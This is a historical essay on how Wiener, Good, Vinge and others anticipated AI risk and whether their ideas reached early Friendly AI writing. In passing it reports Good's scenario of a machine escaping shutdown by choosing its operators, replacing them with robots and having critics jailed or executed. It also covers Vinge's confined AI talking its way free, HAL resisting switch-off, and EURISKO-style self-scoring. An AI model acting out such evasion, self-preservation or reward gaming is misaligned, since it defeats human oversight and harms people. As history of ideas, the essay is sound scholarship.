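score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (mobility of the pieces) + …

and plays the move with the highest total. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on stay fixed, so an opponent can learn its habits and trick it the same way every time. A learning program stops playing now and then and goes back over the record of earlier games. It works out which weights would have matched best with winning, and continues with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, such programs could clearly beat the people who had written them, though they were still clumsy at finishing off a won game. Their authors had chosen the list of things to be weighed but had not chosen the strategy.

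Wiener's next example was nuclear war. He thought learning machines would quite likely help decide when to push the button. They would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of "every interest we have at heart", including national survival.

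Wiener compared the general problem to slavery. Slave owners wanted slaves to be subservient but also intelligent, so that they could help. But "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and Wiener supposed that many clever Greek slaves had come to run their Roman masters' affairs. He thought the catastrophe Butler had foreseen would come nearer as machines worked at higher levels.

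He wrote that for a long time there would always be some level of thinking at which the brain was better than machines. But his argument requires only a machine that is faster than its operators and whose workings they no longer follow, so it applied to the computers of 1960.

To stop such a machine, the operator needs both an off switch and enough warning that something is going wrong. Wiener compared him to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. If he had needed to look up the spell to stop it in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener's modern equivalent was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse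 full of unsellable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Stories about magic often depend on wishes or commands being taken literally, and Wiener retold two more. In the *Arabian Nights* a fisherman frees a genie and finds that it has vowed to kill him. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where his son works arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 in consolation.

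Wiener drew his best-known conclusion from these stories. He wrote that if people use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to intervene, they must make sure that its purpose is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The purpose has to be right beforehand because nobody will be able to correct it afterwards.

Wiener gave no method for getting a machine's purpose right. He ended by applying the same thought to science, which develops over a much longer time than a scientist's life, and denied that it is always better to rush to use new powers.

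### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his answer. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, and it has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, its output contains only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will was an illusion.

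Wiener had begun by attacking this belief, so the two men disagreed openly. But Samuel's points about will and magic do little to weaken Wiener's examples. The bottle factory has no will, and it ruins its owner by carrying out his instruction exactly. Samuel comes close to conceding the point when he writes of "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer who cannot foresee which ones a machine will derive is in much the same position as the man with the monkey's paw. Samuel's own experience also supported Wiener, because his program beat him with a weighting that he had not worked out himself. Samuel was right, though, that Wiener's talk of slaves and Butler's "dominance of the machine" suggests a rebellious will, which the examples in the article do not require.

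Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, opens with the claim that AI is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981 the mathematician P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works, asked Samuel to comment on "The Future of Automatic Machinery", a paper Wiener had written in the early 1950s. Samuel (1981) liked the paper and quoted with approval Wiener's statement that the dangers of machines were only those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". He contrasted it with Wiener's 1960 article, which he thought showed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and he thought events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. In his covering letter, he admitted that he had found it hard to disagree so much with Wiener and still write a satisfactory review.

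Many people could follow the original dispute in the press. Freethink reproduces coverage of both sides, including the headlines "Machines That Think Held Evil" and "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat to Taking Over Man's World".

### Good's argument from 1959 to 1970

Good's first full statement comes on the last page of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), a technical lecture he gave at IBM's research laboratory on 17 December 1958, which the company issued as a report the following June. The lecture was mostly about how far a machine should imitate the brain, and in particular about the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network of artificial nerve cells that learns to classify shapes. Good said that an organisation with an aim learns when it uses experience to change its procedure so that it achieves the aim better. It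 might also improve its method of making those changes, which he called learning of type II, and so on upwards. A machine that could tell when it had found a better way of classifying its experiences could reward itself, and sometimes improve without doing anything in the outside world.

He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if anyone managed it within the next hundred. That meant about 13 to 30 years, or the early 1970s to the late 1980s. Muehlhauser and others have since picked out the passage that follows. In it he wrote that once somebody has built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can set it to work designing a better one. At this point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur", the machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and people will no longer need to work.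 He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

Good did not develop that last sentence. He went on to say that he expected a mechanical brain to be of little use until it approached a critical size, so the world might go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He therefore thought it valuable to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

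Good (1962) reworked the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, written for *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of speculative ideas that he edited. He built up to the explosion in stages. He wrote that the main problem was to make a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times as much, but a baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. In a note, he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had developed before.

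Most of the risks Good discussed in 1962 were social. The machines would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient robots, and they would have to give good political advice to compensate for these problems. They would need to be "properly 'motivated'", but this did not trouble him much, since a homing missile already behaves as if it were motivated. He did notice that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

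He also wanted there to eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. "Oracles of the world unite!" he wrote. He expected all this to happen in 1978, 20 years after his IBM lecture.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is the paper that made Good famous. According to his own note, quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, he based it on talks from October 1962 and January 1963, completed a first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good gives no reason for this claim in his introduction. He moves straight on to his theory that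 the brain stores meanings in overlapping groups of nerve cells, a subject that takes up most of the paper's 58 pages.

The next section contains the famous passage on the "intelligence explosion". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever, and he expected the explosion to leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good expected people to ask the machine how to control it rather than work this out themselves, which is safe only if the machine is already docile enough to answer honestly. In 1959 he had told people to give the machines a suitable aim, but by 1965 he was relying on the first machine's docility for instructions about the rest.

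Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. He also mentioned a story in which a machine refused to design a better one, a worry he had raised about selfish machines in 1962. So he did not claim to be the first to think of the danger, and he pointed readers to earlier versions of it.

Discussions of AI and the Singularity rarely leave this argument out, as Gizmodo has noted. In 1965 Good thought that mankind urgently needed the machine but that it might be uncontrollable. Quoting the argument without the paper's opening sentence or the condition about docility can make him look like a pure alarmist or a pure enthusiast, respectively. He came to doubt the opening sentence late in life.

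At least one reader soon reused Good's sentence in a weaker form. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, that the survival of man "may depend" on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine might take over and make the human race redundant.

In a 1970 article, "Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers", Good gave more thought to safety than he had before. Muehlhauser quotes several passages from it. Good argued that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine in the near future deserved attention because the repercussions would be enormous. He hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and he proposed an association for this purpose.

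Good also considered the suggestion that people could simply switch the machine off, and explained why this might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. Turing had mentioned the power switch in 1951, but only in passing before discussing wounded pride.

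Good then considered a "zombie world" in which people were extinct and machines without consciousness carried on, and he gave it a utility of zero. He thought that many human societies had had a negative utility, because most people in them had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, so he ranked the zombie world above them. By 1982 he was suggesting that people might build the ultraintelligent machine before they had solved the problems of ethics, and then ask it for the solutions. This suggestion resembles his docility proviso of 1965 and has the same weakness.

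### What the three knew of one another

Good worked under Turing as a statistician at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, from 1941. He later recalled that they had talked there about chess-playing machines. He opened his 1962 chapter with Turing's 1950 paper, which he thought had probably helped to provoke the work on learning machines. On the next page he proposed training a machine like a baby, with rewards and punishments, much as Turing had suggested in that paper. Together, these connections are good evidence that Turing influenced Good.

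The evidence is weaker for the intelligence explosion. Good cited a remark he made in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 1951 as an early statement of the idea, so he was hinting at it in the same year as Turing's broadcasts. Either man could have got it from the other in conversation. Good mentioned neither of Turing's talks in his 1959 and 1962 papers.

Another possible clue is that Good used both "critical size" and "explosion" in 1959. Turing's 1950 paper compares some minds to an atomic pile above its critical size, in which one neutron from outside sets off a growing disturbance. In the 1949 lecture that Muehlhauser quotes, von Neumann said that above a "critical size" the process by which automata build other automata could become "explosive". That lecture was not published until 1966, so Good could not have read it in print by then, though he might have heard of it.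 The similar wording is not strong evidence that he had, because after Hiroshima anyone who wanted an image for runaway growth was likely to think of a chain reaction.

Good and Wiener had at least been in touch. Good said in the IBM lecture that Wiener had told him McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper rested on Wiener's own unpublished work. Wiener wrote in the introduction to *Cybernetics* that he had talked with Turing in England in 1947. But Wiener did not mention Turing or Good in his 1960 article, and Good did not mention Wiener's warnings in 1959 or 1962. A year before Wiener's Chicago lecture, Good had already talked about giving machines the aim of serving people, so he cannot have got the idea from that lecture, though he could have read Wiener's 1950 book.

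Turing and Wiener both named an earlier writer, Butler. Wiener also used folk tales and a ghost story, and Good referred his readers to science fiction. None of the three claimed to be the first to fear that machines would take over.

### Where a reader could find the texts

| Text | First public appearance | Later printing | Free online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, "A Heretical Theory" | BBC radio, about 1951 | Sara Turing's biography of her son, 1959; *Philosophia Mathematica*, 1996; Copeland's *The Essential Turing*, 2004 | Yes, from an uncertain date |
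| Turing, "Can Digital Computers Think?" | BBC radio, May 1951 | Apparently 1999, in *Machine Intelligence 15*; *The Essential Turing*, 2004 | Yes, from an uncertain date |
| Wiener's article | Lecture, 1959; *Science*, May 1960 | Similar material in his book *God and Golem, Inc.*, 1964 | Yes, at the latest by about 2019 |
| Good's IBM lecture | IBM report, June 1959 | None known | Yes, from an uncertain date |
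| Good's 1962 chapter | *The Scientist Speculates* | None known | Yes, from an uncertain date |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | *Advances in Computers*, volume 6, 1965 | Three-page extract, Virginia Tech, 2005 | Apparently by 2001 |

Turing's prediction that machines would take control is the least well documented. Listeners heard it once, on the radio, and The Aperiodical reports that no recording of Turing's voice survives. His mother printed the script in her 1959 biography of him, so the 1996 date in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* is that of a reprint. Until 1996, the whole talk was apparently available only in her book and in the archive at King's College, Cambridge. The editors of *Philosophia Mathematica* put it in a new feature for documents "otherwise not readily available". Some people may also have learned of the talks from Andrew Hodges's popular 1983 biography.

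A teenager in the mid-1990s was unlikely to come across Sara Turing's book. He could easily have found Turing's 1950 paper, which anthologies had reprinted from 1956 onwards, but Turing does not predict a takeover in it. An early Friendly AI writer who mentioned Turing in those years may therefore have known only the paper about the imitation game.

Wiener's article was easy to find in print, because most university libraries and many public ones kept back issues of *Science*. His books also sold in paperback. The article was harder to read online. The journal archive JSTOR sells access to libraries, and the free copy on a University of Maryland website was downloaded in November 2019. Earlier free copies may have existed, and Jonah Sinick was quoting the article to other AI safety readers by 2013.

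Good's best-known paper appeared in an expensive annual series for computer scientists, so reading it meant going to a university library. But Vinge quoted its central passage in his 1993 essay on the Singularity, which gave his readers the argument in Good's own words. The oldest electronic version with a firm date on its own record is the extract from Virginia Tech, where Good had taught, dated 5 March 2005, but it was probably not the first. The Internet Archive appears to hold a copy, captured in May 2001, of a transcription on the website of Robert Bradbury, who took part in the Extropians' discussions. If that date is right, someone in Yudkowsky's circle had put Good's paper on the web by the month before *Creating Friendly AI* came out.

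Good's 1959 IBM report had the smallest audience. A company laboratory issued it under a title about perceptrons, and Good did not discuss the intelligence explosion until the final page. The notes to his 1962 chapter cite the report, but the chapter does not mention the report's sentence about giving machines the aim of serving human beings.

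## By what routes could the ideas have travelled?

The best-documented route from Good to the early Friendly AI writers runs through Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He presented the essay at a symposium partly sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and allowed anyone to redistribute it, but only in full. Locus, a science-fiction trade magazine, called it "hugely influential among SF writers".

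### Good's words in Vinge's essay

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might arise in computers, in large networks together with their users, in people very closely linked to computers, or in people whose brains had been biologically improved. He saw no reason why any of these minds would not create even more intelligent ones in even less time.

Vinge then listed people who had foreseen the Singularity. His only example from the 1950s was John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how accelerating progress seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself saw the arrival of superhuman minds as the essence of the Singularity.

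Vinge's source for the 1960s was Good, whom he quoted at length. The extract includes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, his condition that the machine be docile, and his estimate that someone would probably build one within the twentieth century. Vinge commented that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

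Vinge's essay omits the opening sentence of Good's paper, about the survival of man, and replaces his remarks on science fiction with an ellipsis. A later writer who mentions either must have had another source. The copy of the essay on Vinge's university website also misprints "any man" as "any any man", so the same error in a later text could show that its writer copied the quotation from there. Simkin and Roychowdhury used wrong page numbers in a similar way to detect physicists who had copied citations.

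Vinge mentioned neither Turing nor Wiener, and neither is among his thirty listed sources, nine of which are works of fiction. Neither man appears in the version he published in *Whole Earth Review*, *Technological Singularity* (1993), or in his *Bibliography of the Singularity* (2010), a 32-item list that a blogger reposted. That list does include Isaac Asimov's robot story "Runaround". The nearest Vinge came to Turing's and Wiener's warnings was a mention of Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which people have outlawed thinking machines after a "Butlerian Jihad". Readers usually take that name as a reference to Samuel Butler, so Butler's ideas may have reached Vinge's audience without passing through Turing or Wiener.

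The essay also contained ideas about control that are not in Good's passage. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could use their results safely. Vinge described this as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". Vinge thought confinement would fail, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would have years of his own time to devise helpful-sounding advice that would also set him free. He also thought that building rules into the machine would fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

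Still, Vinge wrote that people had "the freedom to establish initial conditions", and that a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one whose core had evolved by fighting. Good's passage contains nothing as close to Friendly AI. If an early Friendly AI writer got the idea of designing a benevolent mind from this essay, the idea came from Vinge rather than Good.

### Did Vinge take the idea from Good?

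Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!", published in *Analog* in March 1966, is about a chimpanzee who becomes highly intelligent because researchers have linked his brain to a computer. Good's paper came out in a volume dated 1965, and magazines buy stories well ahead of publication, so Vinge is very unlikely to have read it before writing the story. He could in principle have seen Good's 1962 chapter, but the story doesn't resemble it much, since no machine in the story designs a better one. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) lists Good's paper under artificial intelligence and "Bookworm, Run!" under intelligence amplification, the enhancement of existing minds.

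Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" led him to the Singularity. In his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, he recalled that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology in the story and found himself over an abyss. He never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human being with the same advantages as the story's protagonist. He did once try something similar, but John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. A novelist can discover the limit on prediction without reading Good, because he cannot imagine what his cleverest characters would think.

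Vinge had a name for that limit by 1982. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls his January 1983 column for *Omni* magazine his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes the column's main passage. There he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole and said that it already haunted a number of science-fiction writers. He named no predecessor and did not describe machines improving machines. That is weak evidence against Good's influence, because few people give credits in a 900-word column.

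In a 2001 interview that the dictionary also quotes, Vinge said he had first used the term on a panel in 1982, when he was thinking about ideas that he and others had already been discussing. Good could have been one of the others. But Vinge said that in the NASA essay, written a decade later, he "also tried to look at precursors", which suggests that he already had the idea when he went looking for earlier versions of it.

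Vinge had certainly heard of Good, as someone who thought about superior beings, long before 1982. In the NASA version of the essay, he attributed to Good a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He thought it might bear on how kindly superhuman minds would behave. He admitted that he could not find where Good had proposed the rule and asked his readers for help, so there is little reason to doubt his clear memory of hearing about it in the 1960s. It is uncertain whether he also knew about the intelligence explosion in those years. He left the rule out of the *Whole Earth Review* version, whose readers would have known Good only from the quotation.

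Vinge most probably came to the limit on prediction through his own fiction, and in 1993 used Good's paper as an authoritative statement of the mechanism. But he gave no source when he described the mechanism to Kelly in *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview that Elon University dates to January 1995. He said that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, they would soon make, "or cause to be made", machines that were smarter still. *Wired*'s readers would have had no reason to think the idea had a source.

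People retelling the story have simplified it, and their readers would suppose that each man had handed the idea to the next. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* puts Good's phrase "ultraintelligent machine" into Vinge's *Omni* column and dates the column ten years late. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* credits von Neumann with first imagining the intelligence explosion, though Vinge had said that the von Neumann remark he quoted was about something else. According to Gizmodo, Good "got the ball rolling".

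### How Yudkowsky found the Singularity

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, posted to the Extropians list on 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) described how he discovered the idea of a singularity. He wrote that he had grown up with Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular book about scientists with extravagant plans for the future, and had wanted to upload his mind, explore the galaxy and build his own planet. Then he borrowed Vinge's *True Names* collection from a library. In the second paragraph of page 47, he read that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down. His first thought was that Vinge was right, and his next was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He put "Staring into the Singularity" online within months.

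This is good testimony. Yudkowsky gave it only about two years after the event, identified the specific paragraph, and named a science-fiction writer, a source that would have impressed few academics. He had some reason to flatter Vinge, who was in a discussion on the list that month, but he also used Vinge's vocabulary, calling superintelligent beings "the Powers" as Vinge had in his 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Vinge's direct influence on Yudkowsky is as well documented as any link in this history.

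However, Yudkowsky's essay discussed machines designing machines, which the sentence on page 47 does not mention. A commenter under *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a list on LessWrong, could not find a copy of the essay older than one updated in 2000. But its main calculation existed by September 1998, when Robin Hanson quoted it to the Extropians in a post that survives in a selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

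It starts from the observation that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. Suppose that computers as intelligent as people take over the work, and that each doubling still costs them two years of their own time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. After it they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

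2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

at which point their speed becomes infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

The feedback is like Good's, but Good made no such calculation. Yudkowsky could have built it from Vinge's remark about ever shorter time scales and the well-known trend in computer speeds. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff had published a similar calculation in 1985, though there is no sign that Yudkowsky knew of it. Because there are several possible sources and no distinctive phrase of Good's appears, the resemblance is weak evidence that Yudkowsky drew on Good.

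Yudkowsky had probably seen Good's words by 1998. In a comment on Vinge's ideas that year, he gave Vinge's forecast as 2005 to 2030, the range in the 1993 essay. That essay quotes Good, including his condition that the machine be docile, so Yudkowsky would have seen the condition too if he read that far. It does not seem to have worried him. In the September post he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical. He was no longer sure that they would refrain from taking people apart for spare atoms, but he thought the Singularity worth pursuing anyway. Vinge had given him a goal in life, but that goal did not yet include making the machine Friendly.

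### The discussion of September 1998

The comment was part of a debate that Hanson organised because he thought people talked about the Singularity without examining it. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists I. J. Good, then aged 81, among the people Hanson invited, along with Drexler, Marvin Minsky (a founder of AI research at MIT) and the roboticist Hans Moravec. None of the four sent a comment, but the invitation shows that at least one person in Yudkowsky's circle knew who Good was and thought he might have something to say about Vinge.

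Hanson headed his comment with a shortened quotation from Good. It joins the two sentences on either side of the ellipsis in Vinge's version, so Hanson very likely took it from Vinge. Max More wrote in his comment that Vinge, like Good, expected an immediate intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both contributed to the same collection, and could have learned Good's name and central claim just by reading the other contributors' comments.

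Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom mentioned Wiener. Yudkowsky warned against giving an AI arbitrary goals, because the words in a goal can change their meaning. An order to serve humans is useless if "humans" can come to mean robots, or if "serve" can come to mean exterminate. Wiener had made a related point in 1960, but Yudkowsky credited his at the time to two fiction writers, Greg Egan and Asimov. Bostrom credited nobody when he imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He found it hard to see why anyone would build one, and thought a machine would acquire unintended values only if its makers had made a serious mistake.

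Two weeks of open argument on the Extropians list followed. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 but computer engineers had not tripled their pace, and that hiring twice as many engineers would not halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that his calculation only illustrated positive feedback and left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He expected the Singularity because he thought he could bring it about himself. He estimated that he would need five years, given as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

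None of the fifteen posts in the selection by Finney and colleagues mentions Turing, Wiener or Good. One post comes close to being an early list of ancestors. In it, Yudkowsky parodied the King James Bible, describing how the Singularity "did make itself known" to one person after another, each of whom saw it as if he had invented it. He included Vinge, Drexler, Hanson, himself and the quantum theorist Michael Nielsen, along with science-fiction authors and students of memes. He was mostly teasing people in the debate, which would explain why Good is missing, although Drexler got a verse without having sent a comment. If Yudkowsky had thought of Good as a founder, he could easily have included him.

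Vinge's expectations had also moved away from Good's scenario of a lone machine designing its successor, which was not among the four outcomes he ranked. He thought the most likely was a very fast transition through networks of many small computers. Second was no Singularity at all, because software proved too difficult. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the idea of humanity and its technology as a single organism.

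### Drexler, Moravec, Regis and Minsky

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) and Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) were the standard popular books on the future of technology among the Extropians. Vinge cited both. He credited Drexler with expecting superhuman machines to arrive soon and threaten the human status quo. He took from Moravec an estimate of when computers would match the brain's raw power. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had put that ten to forty years away. Moravec's web directory at Carnegie Mellon University holds a copy of Vinge's *Whole Earth Review* essay, so ideas probably also passed from Vinge to Moravec.

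Readers of these books could have learned of Turing as the inventor of a test and Wiener as the founder of cybernetics. Drexler discusses Turing's imitation game in his chapter on thinking machines, and Moravec's history of robots covers cybernetics. But nothing suggests that anyone learned from either book that Turing had expected machines to take control, or that Wiener had worried about the purposes people give them. Vinge compared Drexler's confined machines with Good's, but the comparison was his own and does not show that Drexler had read Good.

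Regis's book is the only one of the three that Yudkowsky named in his account. Regis wrote about Drexler and Moravec, so Yudkowsky would have known of nanotechnology and mind uploading before he opened *True Names*. But he said Regis gave him the "small dreams of childhood" that Vinge then replaced. He did not connect the book with Turing, Wiener or Good.

Minsky is the most interesting candidate for a link with Wiener. In a 1984 afterword to a new edition of Vinge's novella "True Names", he argued that when people let a servant choose how to carry out their wishes, it may misinterpret their goals, and they may notice too late to turn back. His examples were Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw". Wiener had used the last two for the same purpose in 1960, and Minsky had joined MIT in 1958, while Wiener was still teaching there. Minsky then added something very like Good's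 mechanism, describing programs that make themselves more powerful and warning that slight carelessness in their design could lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours.

Minsky could easily have taken the examples from Wiener, but both stories are famous enough that he could have known them from elsewhere. It is also doubtful that Yudkowsky saw the afterword in time. The book he borrowed seems to have been the 1987 collection, which has different contents from the 1984 edition. Reed (2006), in *True Names*, lists Minsky among the contributors to a later anthology built around the novella, but that came out in 2001, the same year as *Creating Friendly AI*. Wiener could have influenced Yudkowsky by this route, but both steps are uncertain.

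### Scientists, film-makers and novelists

Good and Minsky both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the film in which the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew. Arthur C. Clarke wrote the novel alongside the film. In his chapter on HAL, he says that Turing settled the question of machine thought in the 1940s, and that Minsky and Good showed in the 1980s, then still in the future, how artificial brains could grow through learning. Clarke introduced Turing's and Good's names to a huge audience, including many teenagers who would never read *Advances in Computers*.

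Clarke did not pass on their warnings. In Clarke's novel, Good has worked out how to grow a brain, but nothing in the chapter leads to an intelligence explosion. HAL goes wrong because the people in charge of the mission have told it to hide the truth from the crew, which conflicts with the purpose its designers gave it. The film may even have influenced Good, who explained in 1970 why people might be unable to switch off an ultraintelligent machine, two years after cinema audiences had watched HAL try to stop the crew from switching it off.

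Minsky also helped the British novelist James P. Hogan with *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979). In the opening, engineers on the Moon ask a computer network to clear a ridge quickly. Lacking common sense, the network bombards the ridge with material from a cargo launcher and nearly kills the people working there. Scientists then install a more advanced system on a space station to find out whether they could still turn it off if it resisted. The plot resembles Wiener's warning about machines that follow instructions literally and Good's doubt about whether people could switch off an advanced machine. Minsky's help is on record, but there is no evidence that he passed on either idea from Wiener or Good, and Hogan could have found both in older stories.

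Cybernetics, Wiener's field, had entered science fiction much earlier. Campbell, who had studied at MIT, edited *Astounding* (later *Analog*) from 1937 until his death in 1971. He printed an article on cybernetics in 1949, within a year of Wiener's book. A character mentions Wiener in Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), a novel about a society that has automated most of its work. These writers mainly took up Wiener's concern about jobs, which was also what the newspapers reported. His argument about a machine's purpose is harder to find in their work.

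Good's mechanism had appeared in the magazines even earlier. In 1932, Campbell published "The Last Evolution", a story in which thinking machines design better ones. After becoming an editor, he bought "Bookworm, Run!" from the young Vinge. Good wrote in 1965 that science fiction had already made his point about the ultraintelligent machine. Good and Vinge may therefore sound alike partly because they had read the same kind of story.

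## What did early Friendly AI texts cite?

*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) has a list of recommended reading near the end. Yudkowsky chose five works of nonfiction, two web essays, nine fiction entries and three films. None of them is by Turing, Wiener or Good.

Most of the nonfiction is about evolution and the human mind. Yudkowsky recommended Matt Ridley's *The Origins of Virtue*, on how altruism evolved; *The Adapted Mind*, a collection on evolutionary psychology; and *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences*. The other two were *Metamagical Themas*, in which Douglas Hofstadter introduces the game theory of altruism, and *The Tao Is Silent*, by the logician Raymond Smullyan. These choices suit the book's main argument, which is that people wrongly expect AIs to be selfish or rebellious because humans often are. Yudkowsky thought evolution had built those traits into humans over millions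 of years, and he wrote that they would no more appear unplanned in a program than pizza would start growing on palm trees. Ridley would have been more useful than Good to a reader who needed convincing of this.

Yudkowsky also explained that he cited the MIT encyclopedia wherever he could, both in this book and in its companion, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, so that readers would need to buy or borrow only one book. A writer who does this will often leave out the work in which an idea first appeared. His list therefore shows mainly what he thought would help a newcomer, and only incidentally what had influenced him.

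The two web essays are "Ethics for Machines", by J. Storrs Hall, and Peter Voss's criticism of it. Yudkowsky listed them as writing "specifically about Friendly AI", so the only predecessors he recommended on his own subject were two recent essays by people in his circle. He did not list Good's 1959 report, which includes a remark about machines' aims, but this part of the list covered only web pages, and the report may not have been online.

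Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* comes first among the fiction, with a note that its first seven pages are "especially noteworthy". Two novels by Greg Egan follow, and Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* is further down.

### A reference list made after the event

The PDF edition of *Creating Friendly AI* also has a formal reference list of 20 entries, six of them fiction, and again none is by Turing, Wiener or Good. But somebody compiled it long after 2001. One entry is a paper that Bostrom published in 2002, and another gives a web page's access date as November 2012. Yudkowsky first published the text as web pages, where he could link to a source instead of listing it. The editors of the PDF presumably turned his links and mentions into references. Bostrom's paper had circulated as a draft in 2001, which would explain how Yudkowsky could mention it.

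The reference list also omits Vinge, the writer whose influence on Yudkowsky is best documented. The absence of Good and Wiener is therefore very weak evidence by itself that they had no influence.

The entries include Machiavelli's *The Prince*, a 1946 Los Alamos report on whether nuclear bombs could ignite the atmosphere, and a 1983 article by Douglas Lenat about EURISKO, a program that learned new rules of thumb. Yudkowsky used EURISKO as a precedent for a technical problem. A learning program needs some internal measure of which of its parts are useful, and a part may find a way to give itself a high score without doing anything useful. He noted that this had happened in Lenat's program about fifteen years earlier. So he was willing to cite scientists of an older generation when they supplied an example he needed.

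He also took care to credit his sources. In his glossary he traced "wirehead", his term for an AI that pursues the indicator of success instead of success itself, to a story by Larry Niven, and mentioned a novel by Spider Robinson on the same theme. He used Moravec's name for the standard imagined method of uploading a mind, in which tiny robots replace the neurons one by one. When he quoted a paragraph from Egan's novel *Diaspora*, he said it had "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity".

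Yudkowsky acknowledged Egan's influence at the time, even though citing Egan would not have impressed academics. He did not acknowledge any influence from Good or Wiener in the opening chapters, the policy chapter or the reading list. The book is almost 280 pages long, so he may mention them in passing elsewhere.

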